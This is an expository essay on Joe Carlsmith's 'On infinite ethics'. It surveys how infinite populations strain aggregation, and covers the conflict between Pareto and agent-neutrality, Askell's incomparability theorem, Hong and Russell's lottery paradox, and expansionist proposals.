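# Joe Carlsmith's "On infinite ethics" and the argument that infinities cannot be ignored

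## The essay and its case that ethics cannot ignore infinities

*On infinite ethics* (2022) is a long essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on what becomes of moral theory if the world contains infinitely many people. Most ethical theories assume that a choice affects a finite number of people, so that one can add up the benefits and harms and compare the sums. Infinite ethics is the small field that drops this assumption. A standard reference in the field is Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* (2011), which starts from the observation that, according to modern cosmology, the world might well contain an infinite number of happy and sad people. Carlsmith examines the main proposals for dealing with such a world and finds serious faults in all of them. He concludes that infinities end the hope for a simple utilitarianism and are a problem for every other moral view too.

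Carlsmith cross-posted the essay from his blog, Hands and Cities, to the forum LessWrong on January 31, 2022. It later became the third chapter of his Oxford doctoral dissertation, *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), under the title "Infinite ethics and the utilitarian dream". In a note introducing the dissertation, Carlsmith calls the chapter "pretty similar" to the original essay. The other two chapters deal with anthropic reasoning (what a person may infer from the fact that she exists) and the argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. All three topics threaten the simplest case for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

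### The vocabulary

Writers on infinite ethics mostly share one set-up. A *location of value* is whatever they assign welfare to: a person, a moment of a life, a region of space-time. A *world* is a complete way things could be, and one can write it as a list of welfare levels, one for each location. So <1, 1, 1, …> is an endless population in which everybody has a life worth 1. These lists are *countably infinite*, which is the smallest infinite size, that of the whole numbers. A *credence* is the probability a person gives to a claim. A *lottery* is a choice that yields different worlds with stated probabilities, say a 40% chance of one infinite world and a 60% chance of another. (Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, call this a prospect.)

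The kind of location one picks matters a good deal. Carlsmith shows this with a pair of worlds adapted from a 1995 paper by Cain. The "zone of suffering" contains an endless line of immortal people, all happy at the start. On day 1 the first person becomes sad and stays sad forever, on day 2 the second person does, and so on. If a happy person counts as 1 and a sad one as −1, the list for day 3 is three −1s followed by endless 1s. On each later day, one more 1 becomes a −1.

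The "zone of happiness" is the zone of suffering with happiness and sadness swapped. The zone of suffering looks good if you judge it day by day, because on any given day only finitely many people are sad and infinitely many are happy. It looks appalling if you judge it person by person, because everyone is happy for a finite time and then miserable forever. The two ways of adding up would have to agree if the population and the number of days were finite. Carlsmith prefers the zone of happiness, partly because he would rather live there, and he mostly treats people as the locations that count.

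### Two ways of affecting infinitely many people

Carlsmith's practical argument is that we may be able to do infinite things. He sees a causal way and an acausal way.

Causing infinite effects would require new physics. According to current science, the speed of light and the growth of entropy keep the causal effects of any action finite. But people may one day learn to create baby universes with infinite space-times, or build hypercomputers that can perform infinitely many steps. Or we may live in a simulation run in a universe with less restrictive physical laws. Carlsmith calls these possibilities "sci-fi stuff".

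Building a baby universe is less remote from ordinary choices than it sounds. Tarsney and Wilkinson point out that nobody alive today has to build one, because anything that makes humanity more likely to survive this century also makes it slightly more likely that our descendants will. They also discuss Boltzmann brains, minds that random fluctuations would assemble long after the stars have gone out, and judge these the nearest thing to an infinity in our causal future that established physics plausibly implies. But nobody can predict how a present choice would affect such minds. Their prospects look the same whatever we do, so they give us no reason to choose one option over another.

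The acausal way relies on mainstream physics but requires an unusual decision theory. Suppose a woman can either give $5,000 to a charity that will save one life with it or spend it on a vacation with her family. Suppose also that the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many people very much like her, facing very similar choices. She can never send them a signal, but they think the way she does, so if she donates, that is strong evidence that they donate too. An evidential decision theorist, who judges an act by what it indicates about the world as well as by what it causes, will therefore count infinitely many lives saved in favor of donating and infinitely many vacations forgone against it. A functional decision theorist, who asks what the best output of the woman's decision procedure would be wherever that procedure runs, reaches the same conclusion.

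Carlsmith asks whether the lives outweigh the vacations, and on what grounds. For one woman, if the life is worth 100 and the vacation 1, donating is better by 99. For infinitely many women, the lives and the vacations each add up to infinity, and infinity minus infinity has no definite value. Matching each life with its vacation and adding up the differences gives the answer everybody wants, but the matching is an extra step that needs its own defence.

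The essay does not mention that a universe with infinitely many near-copies of this woman who donate presumably also has infinitely many who, because of some small difference, go on vacation. The number of donors is then infinite whatever she does. Her choice is evidence about what the copies closest to her do, so the world where she donates and the world where she goes on vacation differ at infinitely many locations. But the number of lives saved is the same in both, so she cannot decide what to do by counting alone.

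### How good is the cosmology?

The acausal route depends on the claim that the universe is infinite. Experts differ on how likely that is, and Carlsmith cites several of them in a footnote. The physicist Sean Carroll calls it an open question. Bostrom wrote in 2011 that the world is probably infinite, since the data favoured a flat or open universe, and such a universe is spatially infinite if space has the simplest topology. In 2023 Tarsney and Wilkinson named two theories that imply an infinite world. One is cosmic inflation, which they describe as influential but still disputed. The other is the dominant "flat-λ" model, at least in some versions, on which the universe lasts forever in a state that can still produce life by chance. On either theory, they write, any local event has infinitely many near-perfect duplicates, with probability 1. They consider the claim that our own causal future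 contains infinitely many locations much less well supported.

Some of the essay's readers deny that evidence could ever support an infinite universe. Measurements of the curvature of space have error bars, and a finite universe with very slight curvature is consistent with them. Even a perfectly flat space can be finite if it joins up with itself, like the screen in an old video game where a ship that leaves on the right comes back on the left. And any region astronomers survey, however large, would be a vanishingly small fraction of an infinite universe.

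This objection is partly right, since no measurement can distinguish an infinite space from a large enough finite one. But cosmologists accept a theory because it explains what they can measure, and then accept what it implies about regions they can't observe. Someone who thinks inflation is about as likely as not, and that inflation probably makes space infinite, has a substantial credence in an infinite universe, based partly on data. The rest of that credence comes from a preference for simple theories and simple shapes of space, and the objectors have a point about that part. Still, the acausal argument doesn't require near certainty that the universe is infinite.

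### Why a small credence is supposed to be enough

Carlsmith expects many readers to dislike both the speculative physics and the decision theory. He answers that disliking a hypothesis is different from being certain that it is false. By Bayes's theorem, the credence in a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

If the prior probability P(H) is zero, the posterior P(H | E) is zero for every E. So if someone gives infinite payoffs zero credence, no evidence could change her mind, not even, in Carlsmith's example, God appearing in front of her with a row of coloured buttons. Her credence should therefore be above zero. On the usual rule of multiplying values by probabilities, an infinite payoff then has infinite expected value, however small its probability.

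This supports two conclusions. The stronger one, infinite fanaticism, is that infinite payoffs should outweigh everything finite. Carlsmith relies only on the weaker one, that some of our lotteries contain infinite worlds, so a theory that cannot rank infinite worlds cannot rank those lotteries. He still stresses the stakes. Saving a thousand lives matters more than saving a hundred, and saving a million matters more than saving a thousand. Saving infinitely many lives saves more than any finite number, so it must matter at least as much as saving any finite number, and very plausibly more.

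The Bayesian argument is about facts, and it is unclear whether we can assign credences to decision theories in the same way. Tarsney and Wilkinson state this condition explicitly, saying that a small credence in non-causal decision theory brings in infinite effects if we treat that uncertainty like uncertainty about the world.

The other weakness is in the essay itself. If every non-zero credence counts, ethics would also have to cover the possibility that the universe is a square circle, or that consciousness is cheesy bread. Carlsmith agrees that this is absurd and that we should look for less demanding standards. He says infinite worlds are different because credible science, credible decision theories and widely accepted religions all involve them, and because we have firm intuitions about them. That seems reasonable, but it means his working test is whether a possibility is credible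 enough, so "non-zero credence is enough" overstates his case.

### The argument from heaven and hell

Carlsmith has a separate, theoretical argument for those who insist on ignoring infinities in practice. Suppose you were God, choosing whether to create an infinite heaven or an infinite hell. Nobody would decide by flipping a coin, so we already make at least one moral judgement about infinite worlds, and it is natural to look for others and for the principles behind them. Moral philosophers routinely test theories on merely possible cases, and few of them drop a case because it is physically impossible. Carlsmith also hopes to learn from the ways theories fail in infinite cases, as a scientist hopes for data that will overturn an established theory.

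This argument depends on the premise that a moral theory should cover cases nobody will ever face, but it doesn't require an unusual decision theory or any claims about cosmology.

### The case that value is finite

The most developed opposing case came out a year before the essay. In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that any decision can affect only a finite amount of value, unless physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. They allow that the universe as a whole may be infinite, since their claim is only about the part a decision can reach.

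That part is limited in space, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light could never reach anything now more than about 14.5 billion light-years away. (This limit holds as long as the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density stays below −1/3, and they cite a measured value of −0.98 ± 0.06.) It is limited in time, because ordinary matter decays, black holes evaporate, and eventually nothing anyone did affects what happens. And it is limited in information, because a finite region with finite energy can store only so many bits, about 8.3 × 10^121 for the reachable universe on one standard bound. Whoever does the valuing is a physical thing and has to represent the comparison. Finitely many bits allow finitely many distinguishable states, so the best reachable state is a finite number of steps above the worst.

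What about a person who thinks one good infinitely better than another, as many people would say a human life is infinitely better than any number of bananas? Sandberg and Manheim show that finite numbers can capture this too. Take three goods, with A infinitely preferred to B and B to C, and suppose the universe has room for at most M of each. Let each C be worth 1, each B worth M + 1, and each A worth (M + 1)². A single A now outweighs all the Bs and Cs that could ever exist. (The 2021 preprint gives A a weight of M² + 1, which is slightly too low, since M of B plus M of C come to M² + 2M. The correction does no harm to the argument.)

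The obvious reply is Carlsmith's: physics may be wrong. Sandberg and Manheim concede that they cannot refute this, but they give several reasons why it does less than it seems to:

- New physics usually keeps the old results and adds restrictions. Relativity and quantum mechanics both ruled out things that classical mechanics had allowed. That physics will change is no reason to think it will change in the direction of infinities.
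- Several things would have to go wrong together. Either we are mistaken about the accelerating expansion or dark energy will change its behaviour for good, and in addition proton decay and every other late process that destroys structure must fail to happen.
- The usual arguments for multiplying value by probability, however small the probability, rely on repeated bets or on the chance to hedge. Which laws of physics are true is a single bet that nobody can repeat or hedge.
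- Some probabilities are too small to mean anything. Imagine Robert, who gives up a certain $1 for a 10^−100 chance of $100 billion. Bank statements, newspapers and the word of all his friends might yield odds of 10^50 to 1 that he had won, and he still ought to conclude that he had not. It is absurd to choose an outcome that one could never come to believe in.

The first two points lower the probability of infinite effects, but not to zero, and the paper acknowledges in its conclusion that any chance that it is wrong would make the expected value infinite. Its case therefore depends mainly on the last two points. The argument about Robert does not seem adequate.

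Sandberg and Manheim give a generous limit on how strong evidence can be, at odds of about e^(10^123) to 1. A sensible credence that physicists are wrong about the far future of dark energy is much higher than those odds would allow. The remaining objection is to multiplying through by tiny probabilities. It is a serious argument against fanaticism, but it does not help someone choose between two options that differ only in what happens if the physicists are wrong.

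Sandberg and Manheim's answer to the acausal route is weaker. They note that non-causal decision theories do not by themselves imply infinite value, since the universe may be finite even beyond our reach. They also find it "a bit perverse" to use such theories against consequentialism, when the main arguments for them appeal to good consequences. Neither point helps much if the universe does contain infinitely many duplicates. Their answer depends mainly on the premise that only causal effects matter, which evidential decision theorists reject.

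In the comments under *On infinite ethics*, Manheim objected that the theories which posit an infinite universe also suggest that we can affect only a finite part of it. Carlsmith replied that he had said so himself, and that the practical case rests on the remaining chance that physics is wrong and on acausal influence. Manheim answered that people with limited time need more than a non-zero chance before they take up a question. He argued that ideas get attention by being plausible or interesting, so a very interesting idea should face a higher burden of proof. He also distrusted the intuitions involved. A program trained only on small black cats may reject a large grey cat and accept a small black dog, and he thinks philosophers make the same mistake when they extend a rule from familiar cases to infinite ones. This is a good reason to be cautious about elaborate principles, but it does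 little to weaken the judgement that heaven is better than hell.

### Infinity as the limit of something finite

A different objection, from a commenter with a physicist's outlook, is that infinities make sense only as limits of finite processes. Suppose one person throws numbered balls into a room, one every second, and another person throws one out every two seconds. If the second person throws out only the even-numbered balls, all the odd ones remain after infinite time. If they throw the balls out in the order they came in, none remain. Yet at every finite time, the room holds the same number of balls in both cases. The number left after infinite time is therefore undefined until one specifies how the process runs, and the commenter suspects that the puzzles of infinite ethics are similar.

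The suggested solution is to make everything finite, calculate, and only then take the limit. For example, if one world gains a happy person every day forever and another gains one every other day, both totals are infinite. But if each world survives to the next day with probability γ, slightly below 1, the expected totals are 1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ²). Both are finite, and the first is 1 + γ times the second. As γ approaches 1, this ratio approaches 2, so the method ranks the first world as twice as good.

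Carlsmith replied by asking whether this view makes it impossible for a machine to create one immortal happy person per day, forever. If the machine is possible, then one can restate many of the essay's infinite worlds as machines that never stop, and ask which machine to switch on. Fixing the order does not remove the difficulty either, because one can still rearrange one machine's output into the other's, and the two still look equally good. The commenter accepted that the method gives up full impartiality between locations, and thought this harmless. The objection then amounts to a theory of infinite ethics, with drawbacks like those of its rivals.

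The essay also responds to the blunter view that infinities do not exist at all. Carlsmith borrows Bostrom's point that assuming finitude distorts other choices. Someone who assumed it would refuse to fund research that rests on an infinite hypothesis, and would keep insisting that the universe is finite even as contrary evidence accumulated. This counts against anyone who gives infinities zero credence. It has less force against Sandberg and Manheim, who keep a small credence and dispute what should follow from it.

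Physics could settle some of this disagreement. If astronomers found that space curves back on itself everywhere, the spatial version of the acausal argument would fail, and a discovery that dark energy is fading might reopen the causal route. Astronomy will not show whether a distant duplicate's choice belongs among the effects of one's own, or whether a one-off chance of a trillionth deserves its full weight, because those are questions for decision theory. The argument from heaven and hell depends on what ethical theory is for. If it is a tool for the decisions people actually face, Manheim can fairly ask for an example in which infinities change the answer. Carlsmith also wants it to explain what makes one world better than another, and a theory that does this must apply to infinite worlds even if ours turns out to be finite.

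## Why attractive principles conflict in infinite worlds

The simplest way to compare two worlds is to add up the welfare in each and prefer the larger sum. This is totalism, and it runs into trouble as soon as the population is infinite. Take a world with infinitely many people at +2 and infinitely many at −1. Carlsmith points out that its total depends on the order in which one counts them:

- Count one +2 and then two −1s, over and over, and the running total goes 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0 and never settles.
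- Alternate +2 and −1, and it rises without limit.
- Count three −1s after each +2, and it falls without limit.

The people and their lives are the same in all three counts. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004), in *Infinite Utilitarianism*, therefore allow a sum over people only if every order gives the same finite result. Lives worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on pass this test because they add up to 1 in any order. The series 1/2 − 1/3 + 1/4 − 1/5 … fails because it adds up to about 0.307 in that order but grows without limit if one takes the positive terms in longer and longer runs. One could insist on the natural order of moments in time, but people have no natural order, since they can be listed by age, height or surname.

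Fixing the order in which welfare is added up wouldn't be enough. An infinite world where everyone has welfare 1 and an infinite world where everyone has welfare 2 have the same infinite total in every order, so a totalist has no reason to prefer the happier one.

### Infinitarian paralysis

Infinite totals also don't change when one adds or subtracts something finite. If the world contains infinite happiness and infinite misery, neither ending world hunger nor causing a famine changes either total. Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis, and he thinks any theory that implies it must be rejected. He argues that the problem extends well beyond totalism. A finite change doesn't alter an average over infinitely many people, and giving extra weight to the worst off doesn't help. Even views that treat total well-being as one consideration among several can't use it to compare such acts.

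Carlsmith's quick answer is to count the welfare an act adds and ignore the total. If infinitely many people each have welfare 1, raising ten of them to 2 adds 10, which is worth doing. Lauwers and Vallentyne defend a more formal version, which they call Zero Independence. Under this principle, adding the same third world to both worlds being compared, location by location, never changes their ranking, so we can subtract whatever the two have in common and compare what remains. Tarsney and Wilkinson likewise find that many ways of extending totalism let us reason as if only the part of the world we can affect existed, provided that part is finite.

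Subtracting the common background seems to solve the problem of paralysis for acts with finite effects. It helps much less with the donor who has infinitely many duplicates, because it leaves an endless list of gains of 100 and losses of 1, and its sum again depends on the order of the terms.

### Pareto against Agent-neutrality

Instead of summing welfare, one could start from principles that hardly anybody would dispute. Carlsmith's version of Pareto is that if two worlds contain the same people, and one world is better for infinitely many of them and worse for none, that world is better. Agent-neutrality is the principle that two worlds are equally good if the people in one can be matched one to one with the people in the other at equal welfare. It captures the thought that, given how well everyone is doing, it doesn't matter who they are.

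The two principles contradict each other. Carlsmith adapts the following case from a 1995 paper by Luc Van Liedekerke:

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | … |
| w2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |

Persons 3, 7, 11 and so on are better off in w2, and nobody is worse off, so w2 is better by Pareto. But we can also pair the people at welfare 1 in w1 with those at welfare 1 in w2, in order, so that person 1 is paired with person 1, 5 with 3, and 9 with 5. We can pair the people at welfare 0 the same way, matching 2 with 2, 3 with 4, and 4 with 6. None of these lists ends, so everyone in each world gets exactly one partner at the same welfare. By Agent-neutrality, the worlds are therefore equally good.

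This can't happen with finitely many people. If one world has 25 people at 1 and the other has 50, the pairing stops after 25. The conflict arises because we can pair an infinite collection with a part of itself, as when we pair the whole numbers with the even numbers.

A second case comes from the philosophers Joel David Hamkins and Barbara Montero. In w3 there is one person for every integer, and person i has welfare i. In w4 each of these people has 1 more unit of welfare, so w4 is better by Pareto. But person i in w3 has the same welfare as person i − 1 in w4, so the worlds are equal by Agent-neutrality. The principles would also conflict if everyone had gained or lost a million units.

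Hamkins and Montero concluded that Pareto is false in infinite worlds, because what matters is the pattern of welfare and not who has it. Lauwers and Vallentyne defend Pareto with an argument that builds up the gain in stages:

1. Start with everyone at 0 and raise one person to 1. Both sums are finite and the new one is larger, so the world is better.
2. Raise everyone else to 1. Nobody loses, so the result is at least as good as before.
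3. Hence a world of all 1s is better than a world of all 0s.
4. By Zero Independence, add w3 to both sides. The 0s become w3 and the 1s become w4, so w4 is better than w3.

Hamkins and Montero accept the principles behind the first three steps, so they have to agree that giving everybody one more unit sometimes makes a world better. The fourth step is easier to resist, because Zero Independence compares each location with the same location in the other world, and someone who thinks only the pattern matters will see no reason to do that.

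Carlsmith's impression is that most people in the field drop Agent-neutrality, and he gives a further reason for doing so. In his example, there is an endless line of people, each with welfare of −1, and pressing a button adds another endless line of people at −1. One can pair off the populations before and after, so Agent-neutrality implies that pressing the button does no harm, which is very hard to believe.

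Carlsmith still finds Agent-neutrality hard to give up. A world w7, with the same pattern as w3 but entirely different people, looks exactly as good as w3. It also looks exactly as good as w4, because it doesn't matter which of the new people is labeled number 0. But w7 can't be exactly as good as both if w4 is better than w3.

### Incomparability and the money pump

The usual way to keep Pareto is to say that w7 is incomparable with both w3 and w4, meaning that it is neither better nor worse than either, nor equally good. Someone choosing between incomparable worlds may take either.

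Carlsmith objects that this makes a person exploitable. Suppose God is about to create w3, and somebody offers w4 instead for $1. God pays, since infinitely many people gain. Somebody then offers w7 in exchange for w4. The two are incomparable, so God may accept, and does. Finally, somebody offers w3 in exchange for w7 (Carlsmith's text has "w8" here, but the argument needs w7). These are incomparable too, so God may accept again, and ends up with w3 and $1 less.

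Defenders of incomparability could reply that earlier trades constrain later ones. After swapping w4 for w7, God must treat w7 as equal to w4, for example, and so refuse w3. Carlsmith thinks any such choice would be arbitrary, since God doesn't believe that w7 is as good as w4. But a weaker rule against accepting anything worse than what one has already turned down would be enough. God turned down w4 by swapping it for w7, and w3 is worse than w4, so God refuses w3 without having to decide how good w7 is. Under this rule, two people with identical options may have to choose differently because of their pasts, but that seems tolerable.

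The money pump also isn't specific to infinite worlds. Someone who can't rank a job in Rome against one in Oslo, and would pay a little for a higher salary in Rome, is vulnerable to the same three trades.

A harder problem, which Hong and Russell (2024) mention in a note in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, concerns lotteries. The worlds above can illustrate it. Two lotteries depend on the toss of a fair coin. The first gives w4 on heads and w7 on tails, and the second gives w7 on heads and w3 on tails. However the coin lands, the results are incomparable, so it seems the first lottery isn't better. But the second lottery offers the same chances as a third, which gives w3 on heads and w7 on tails. The first is clearly better than the third, since it gives w4 instead of w3 on heads and the same world on tails. A defender of incomparability has to deny either that equal chances make lotteries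 equally good, or that a better lottery must have a better result in at least one case. Denying the latter seems less bad, but it is still a real drawback.

### Askell's theorem

If incomparable worlds were rare, one might accept all this as a local nuisance. The philosopher Amanda Askell argues that they are nearly universal. In her doctoral thesis, *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (2018), she starts from four axioms about the relation "at least as good as":

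- Pareto, in a version that requires only one person to gain.
- Transitivity: if A matches or beats B, and B matches or beats C, then A matches or beats C.
- The Permutation Principle: for any pair of worlds, and any way of reassigning their people to each other's roles, there is another pair that is exactly the same except for who plays which role.
- Qualitativeness: if two pairs of worlds are exactly alike except for who is who, their rankings are the same.

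The last axiom, Qualitativeness, resembles Agent-neutrality but is much weaker. Agent-neutrality ranks any two worlds with the same welfare pattern as equal. Qualitativeness only requires matching pairs of worlds to be ranked the same way, and the match includes facts about which people exist in both worlds of a pair and who gains or loses between them. Qualitativeness is therefore consistent with Pareto.

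A small case that the theorem covers shows how the argument works. Let X and Y be two endless groups of people. In world P, everyone in X is at 1 and everyone in Y is at 2. In world Q it is the other way round. Most people would probably call P and Q equally good. Now split X into two endless halves, X1 and X2, and consider another pair, P* and Q*:

| Group | P | Q | P* | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
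| X1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| X2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Between P and Q, infinitely many people go from 1 to 2 and infinitely many go from 2 to 1. The same is true between P* and Q*, so the two pairs match once people's roles are suitably reassigned. Suppose P is at least as good as Q. Then, by Qualitativeness, P* is at least as good as Q*. But by Pareto, Q is better than P*, since X1 is better off and nobody is worse off. For the same reason, Q* is better than P. So P is at least as good as Q, which is better than P*, which is at least as good as Q*, which is better than P. By Transitivity, P would be better than itself.

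Splitting Y instead of X shows in the same way that Q isn't at least as good as P. The two worlds are incomparable.

Askell extends the result to worlds that share only some of their people, or none. Suppose two infinite worlds have no people in common but have the same two welfare levels. One person in a thousand is happy in the first world, and all but one in a thousand are happy in the second. These worlds are also incomparable. Facts about where or when people live can't make the worlds comparable, because those facts are the same in the matching pair. Anyone who accepts the axioms must therefore reject expansionism, which ranks worlds by the welfare inside growing regions of space-time.

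She illustrates how rarely Pareto applies with a game in which two players toss coins forever, and a player wins a round by getting heads when the other gets tails. One world being better than another by Pareto is like one player never losing a round. But she grants that if our acts have only finite effects, a modest strengthening of Pareto is enough to rank all their outcomes. This agrees with Carlsmith's quick answer to paralysis.

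The Permutation Principle is probably the easiest of the four axioms to doubt. Some philosophers hold that a person could not have had different parents, in which case Bill Clinton could not have played the role of his own father. Askell replies that we can rank impossible worlds too. She argues that if John is happy in one world and miserable in another, the first is better even if he has different parents in the second. She also replies that the matching pairs need to agree only in ethically relevant respects. This second reply is stronger because it doesn't rely on impossible worlds. To reject it, an opponent has to find features that are essential to who someone is, morally important, and shared by the people in one world but missing from those in the other.

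Askell thinks the remaining axioms are even harder to give up. Without Qualitativeness, the ranking could depend on whether somebody is Barack Obama or a person exactly like him. Larry Temkin has argued against Transitivity, saying that different considerations can matter in different comparisons. Askell replies that once we see the matching pairs, we lose confidence in the considerations that compete with Pareto.

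She concludes that every response has a serious drawback, including accepting the incomparability. Suppose someone can cure 50 sick people without giving anything up. Doing so will change who meets whom, and eventually who is born. Either way, infinitely many future people will be at welfare level 1 and infinitely many at 0, but who those people are will depend on the choice. The outcomes are therefore incomparable, so a consequentialist can't easily say that leaving the 50 sick is wrong.

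Askell argues that a version of the theorem applies to permissibility too, which challenges Kantians who appeal to a duty to help. This version assumes that an act is wrong if it leaves infinitely many people worse off than an alternative would and nobody better off, along with counterparts of the other axioms. Someone who accepts all of these has to allow leaving the 50 sick, or even torturing them. A very strict Kantian could reject the premise about outcomes, as she acknowledges, but most people who believe in moral duties think that enough harm can override them.

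### People and times

Pareto can conflict with itself if we treat times, as well as people, as locations. We can picture the zones of suffering and happiness as two grids, each with a row for every person and a column for every day. Comparing the grids by column shows that the zone of suffering is better on every day, but comparing them by row shows that it is worse for every person.

Carlsmith gives another example, adapted from Frank Arntzenius, in which every life is finite. Alice lives in a room, then Bob, then Cindy, and so on forever. Each of them has 100 happy years in one world and 1,000 slightly less happy years in the other. The longer lives are better overall for every person, but the room's occupant is less happy at every moment. Carlsmith chooses the longer lives for the same reason he prefers the zone of happiness.

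Hamkins and Montero use the same difference between comparing lives and comparing days to argue against Pareto. Dan and Daniela both travel from hell to heaven, through days worth …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …, and Dan is one day ahead. He is better off than she is on every day, yet their lives contain exactly the same daily values. Askell replies that this counts only against applying Pareto to times, because Pareto applied to people doesn't imply that Dan's life is better.

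Wilkinson (2020) notes in *Infinite aggregation* that no view can hold both that a world improves when every region of space and time gains value and that it improves when every person does. One therefore has to choose between these principles. He shows that choosing the principle about people leads to serious problems, including incomparability between worlds.

### People and chances

In the July 2024 draft mentioned above, which Hong and Russell published in *Noûs* that November, the columns of the grid are possible outcomes instead of days. Their clearest case involves a hotel with infinitely many guests, divided into a red team and a blue team. Each team consists of cohorts, with 2^(n²) people in cohort n, so the first three cohorts have 2, 16 and 512 members. There are two ways of giving out cake, and both depend on how many tosses a fair coin takes to land heads.

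In "One Team Wins", a separate toss picks a team, and if the first heads comes on toss n, everyone in cohort n of that team gets a cake. In "Both Teams Can Win", everyone in cohort n of both teams gets a cake if the first heads comes on toss n + 1, and nobody gets one if it comes on the first toss.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Cakes if one team wins | Cakes if both can win |
|---|---|---|---|
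| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 512 | 32 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 65,536 | 1,024 |

A guest in cohort n has a 1/2^(n+1) chance of getting a cake in both games. The games are equally good for every guest, so it seems they are equally good overall. This is Pareto applied to people's prospects, or *ex ante* Pareto. But "One Team Wins" gives out more cake however the coins land, and an option that is sure to turn out better should be better. Hong and Russell call this principle Statewise Dominance.

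Carlsmith's quick answer doesn't help here, because each game gives out only a finite number of cakes in any outcome. The conflict remains even though one can count exactly what each game adds.

Hong and Russell prove that the problem doesn't depend on utilitarianism, or on multiplying values by probabilities. Besides the two principles just described, the proof needs only two weak assumptions about trade-offs. One is that large enough benefits to some people can outweigh a loss to others. The other is that a large enough good can make up for losing a different good that was no more likely. At least one of the four has to go:

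- Without Statewise Dominance, one may prefer an option while knowing for certain that it will turn out worse.
- Without the assumption about chances, one guest's small chance of a single cake can be better for him than twice that chance of a hundred cakes.
- Without trade-offs between people, either some people count for more than others, or almost nothing is better than anything else. On the purest view of this kind, saving a drowning child doesn't improve the world if it muddies the rescuer's shoes.
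- Without *ex ante* Pareto, an option can be better for every single person and still be worse overall.

Hong and Russell find all four responses radical and don't choose between them. Giving up *ex ante* Pareto looks like the least bad. The expected number of cakes is infinite in both games, so comparing them person by person amounts to adding up an infinite grid by rows, which may not give the same result as adding it up by columns. Each column is something that could actually happen, whereas a row is only one guest's chances. One can also drop the principle for chances but keep it for outcomes, so that a world that is better for everyone is still a better world. But Hong and Russell point out the disturbing consequence that exposing everyone to a small risk of some harm can be worse than exposing everyone to a larger risk of the same harm.

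## Expansionism and its rivals

A theory of infinite ethics also has to guide choices under uncertainty. Suppose you can either create an infinite world where everyone has welfare 2, or toss a coin that creates a world of 4s on heads and a world of 1s on tails. If the same people exist in all three worlds, Pareto ranks the 4s above the 2s and the 2s above the 1s, but that doesn't settle whether to take the gamble. With a finite population, you would weight each world's total welfare by its probability, but here all three totals are infinite. Real choices look more like the coin toss than a choice between certain outcomes, so Carlsmith looks for theories that can rank lotteries as well as worlds.

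The most developed attempt is expansionism, the view that compares worlds by the welfare inside a growing region of space-time.

### Counting outwards

The philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed a version for worlds in 1997. It works like this:

1. Take two worlds with exactly the same locations, and pick a starting point.
2. Draw a bounded region around it, and keep enlarging the region by a band of constant width in all directions.
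3. At each stage, add up the welfare inside the region in each world and take the difference.
4. If one world eventually leads by more than some fixed amount and keeps that lead, whatever the starting point, it is better.

The world <2, 3, 4, 5, …> is better than <1, 2, 3, 4, …> by this rule, because its lead grows by 1 with every new location. The rule requires all starting points to agree, which limits it a good deal. Carlsmith compares a line of 0s with the line <…, −1, −1, −1, 100, 1, 1, 1, …>. If you start at the 100, the second line stays ahead by 100. If you start s places to its left, the difference settles at 100 − 2s, which is negative once s is above 50. The rule therefore ranks neither line above the other.

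The rule also needs locations with a natural order, which space-time has and people lack. Expanding through people by height, starting at 170 cm, could give an infinite sum from the start because, as Wilkinson points out, an infinite universe would contain infinitely many people between 169 and 171 cm. By contrast, a bounded region of space-time can hold only a finite amount of most plausible kinds of value.

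In 2014 Frank Arntzenius extended the rule to lotteries. His method replaces each lottery with a single list of the expected welfare at each location, and then compares the lists as if they were worlds. In this example from *On infinite ethics*, a fair coin decides each lottery:

| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A, heads | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
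| Lottery A, tails | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | … |
| Lottery A, expected | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | … |
| Lottery B, heads | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | … |
| Lottery B, tails | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 | … |
| Lottery B, expected | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 18 | … |
| Running lead of B | −1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 7 | 16 | 30.5 | … |

B is behind for two locations, then takes the lead and keeps it, so B is the better lottery. Neither lottery needs a score.

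Wilkinson (2020) notes in *Infinite aggregation and risk* that Bostrom and Meacham separately proposed comparing lotteries location by location. Wilkinson considers Arntzenius's proposal untenable and has developed an alternative. Hong and Russell's hotel example gives one reason for doubt. If the guests eat in their rooms, each room's expected welfare is the same in both games, so the running difference is always zero. The method then gives no reason to prefer "One Team Wins", even though that game is certain to hand out more cake.

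Expected values can also fail for reasons unrelated to the number of locations. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) argues that our evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution that neither expected value theory nor several proposed extensions of it can evaluate. He shows that a strong enough extension can evaluate it.

### Moving the planets closer together

Carlsmith's first complaint about expansionism is that it gives too much weight to spacing. In an endless line of utopian planets, spaced 10 units apart and never in contact with one another, the first 9,000 units in one direction contain 900 utopias. If the planets are moved to 9 units apart, the same stretch contains 1,000. The first 90,000 units gain 1,000 utopias, and the gain at distance d is about d/90, which has no upper limit.

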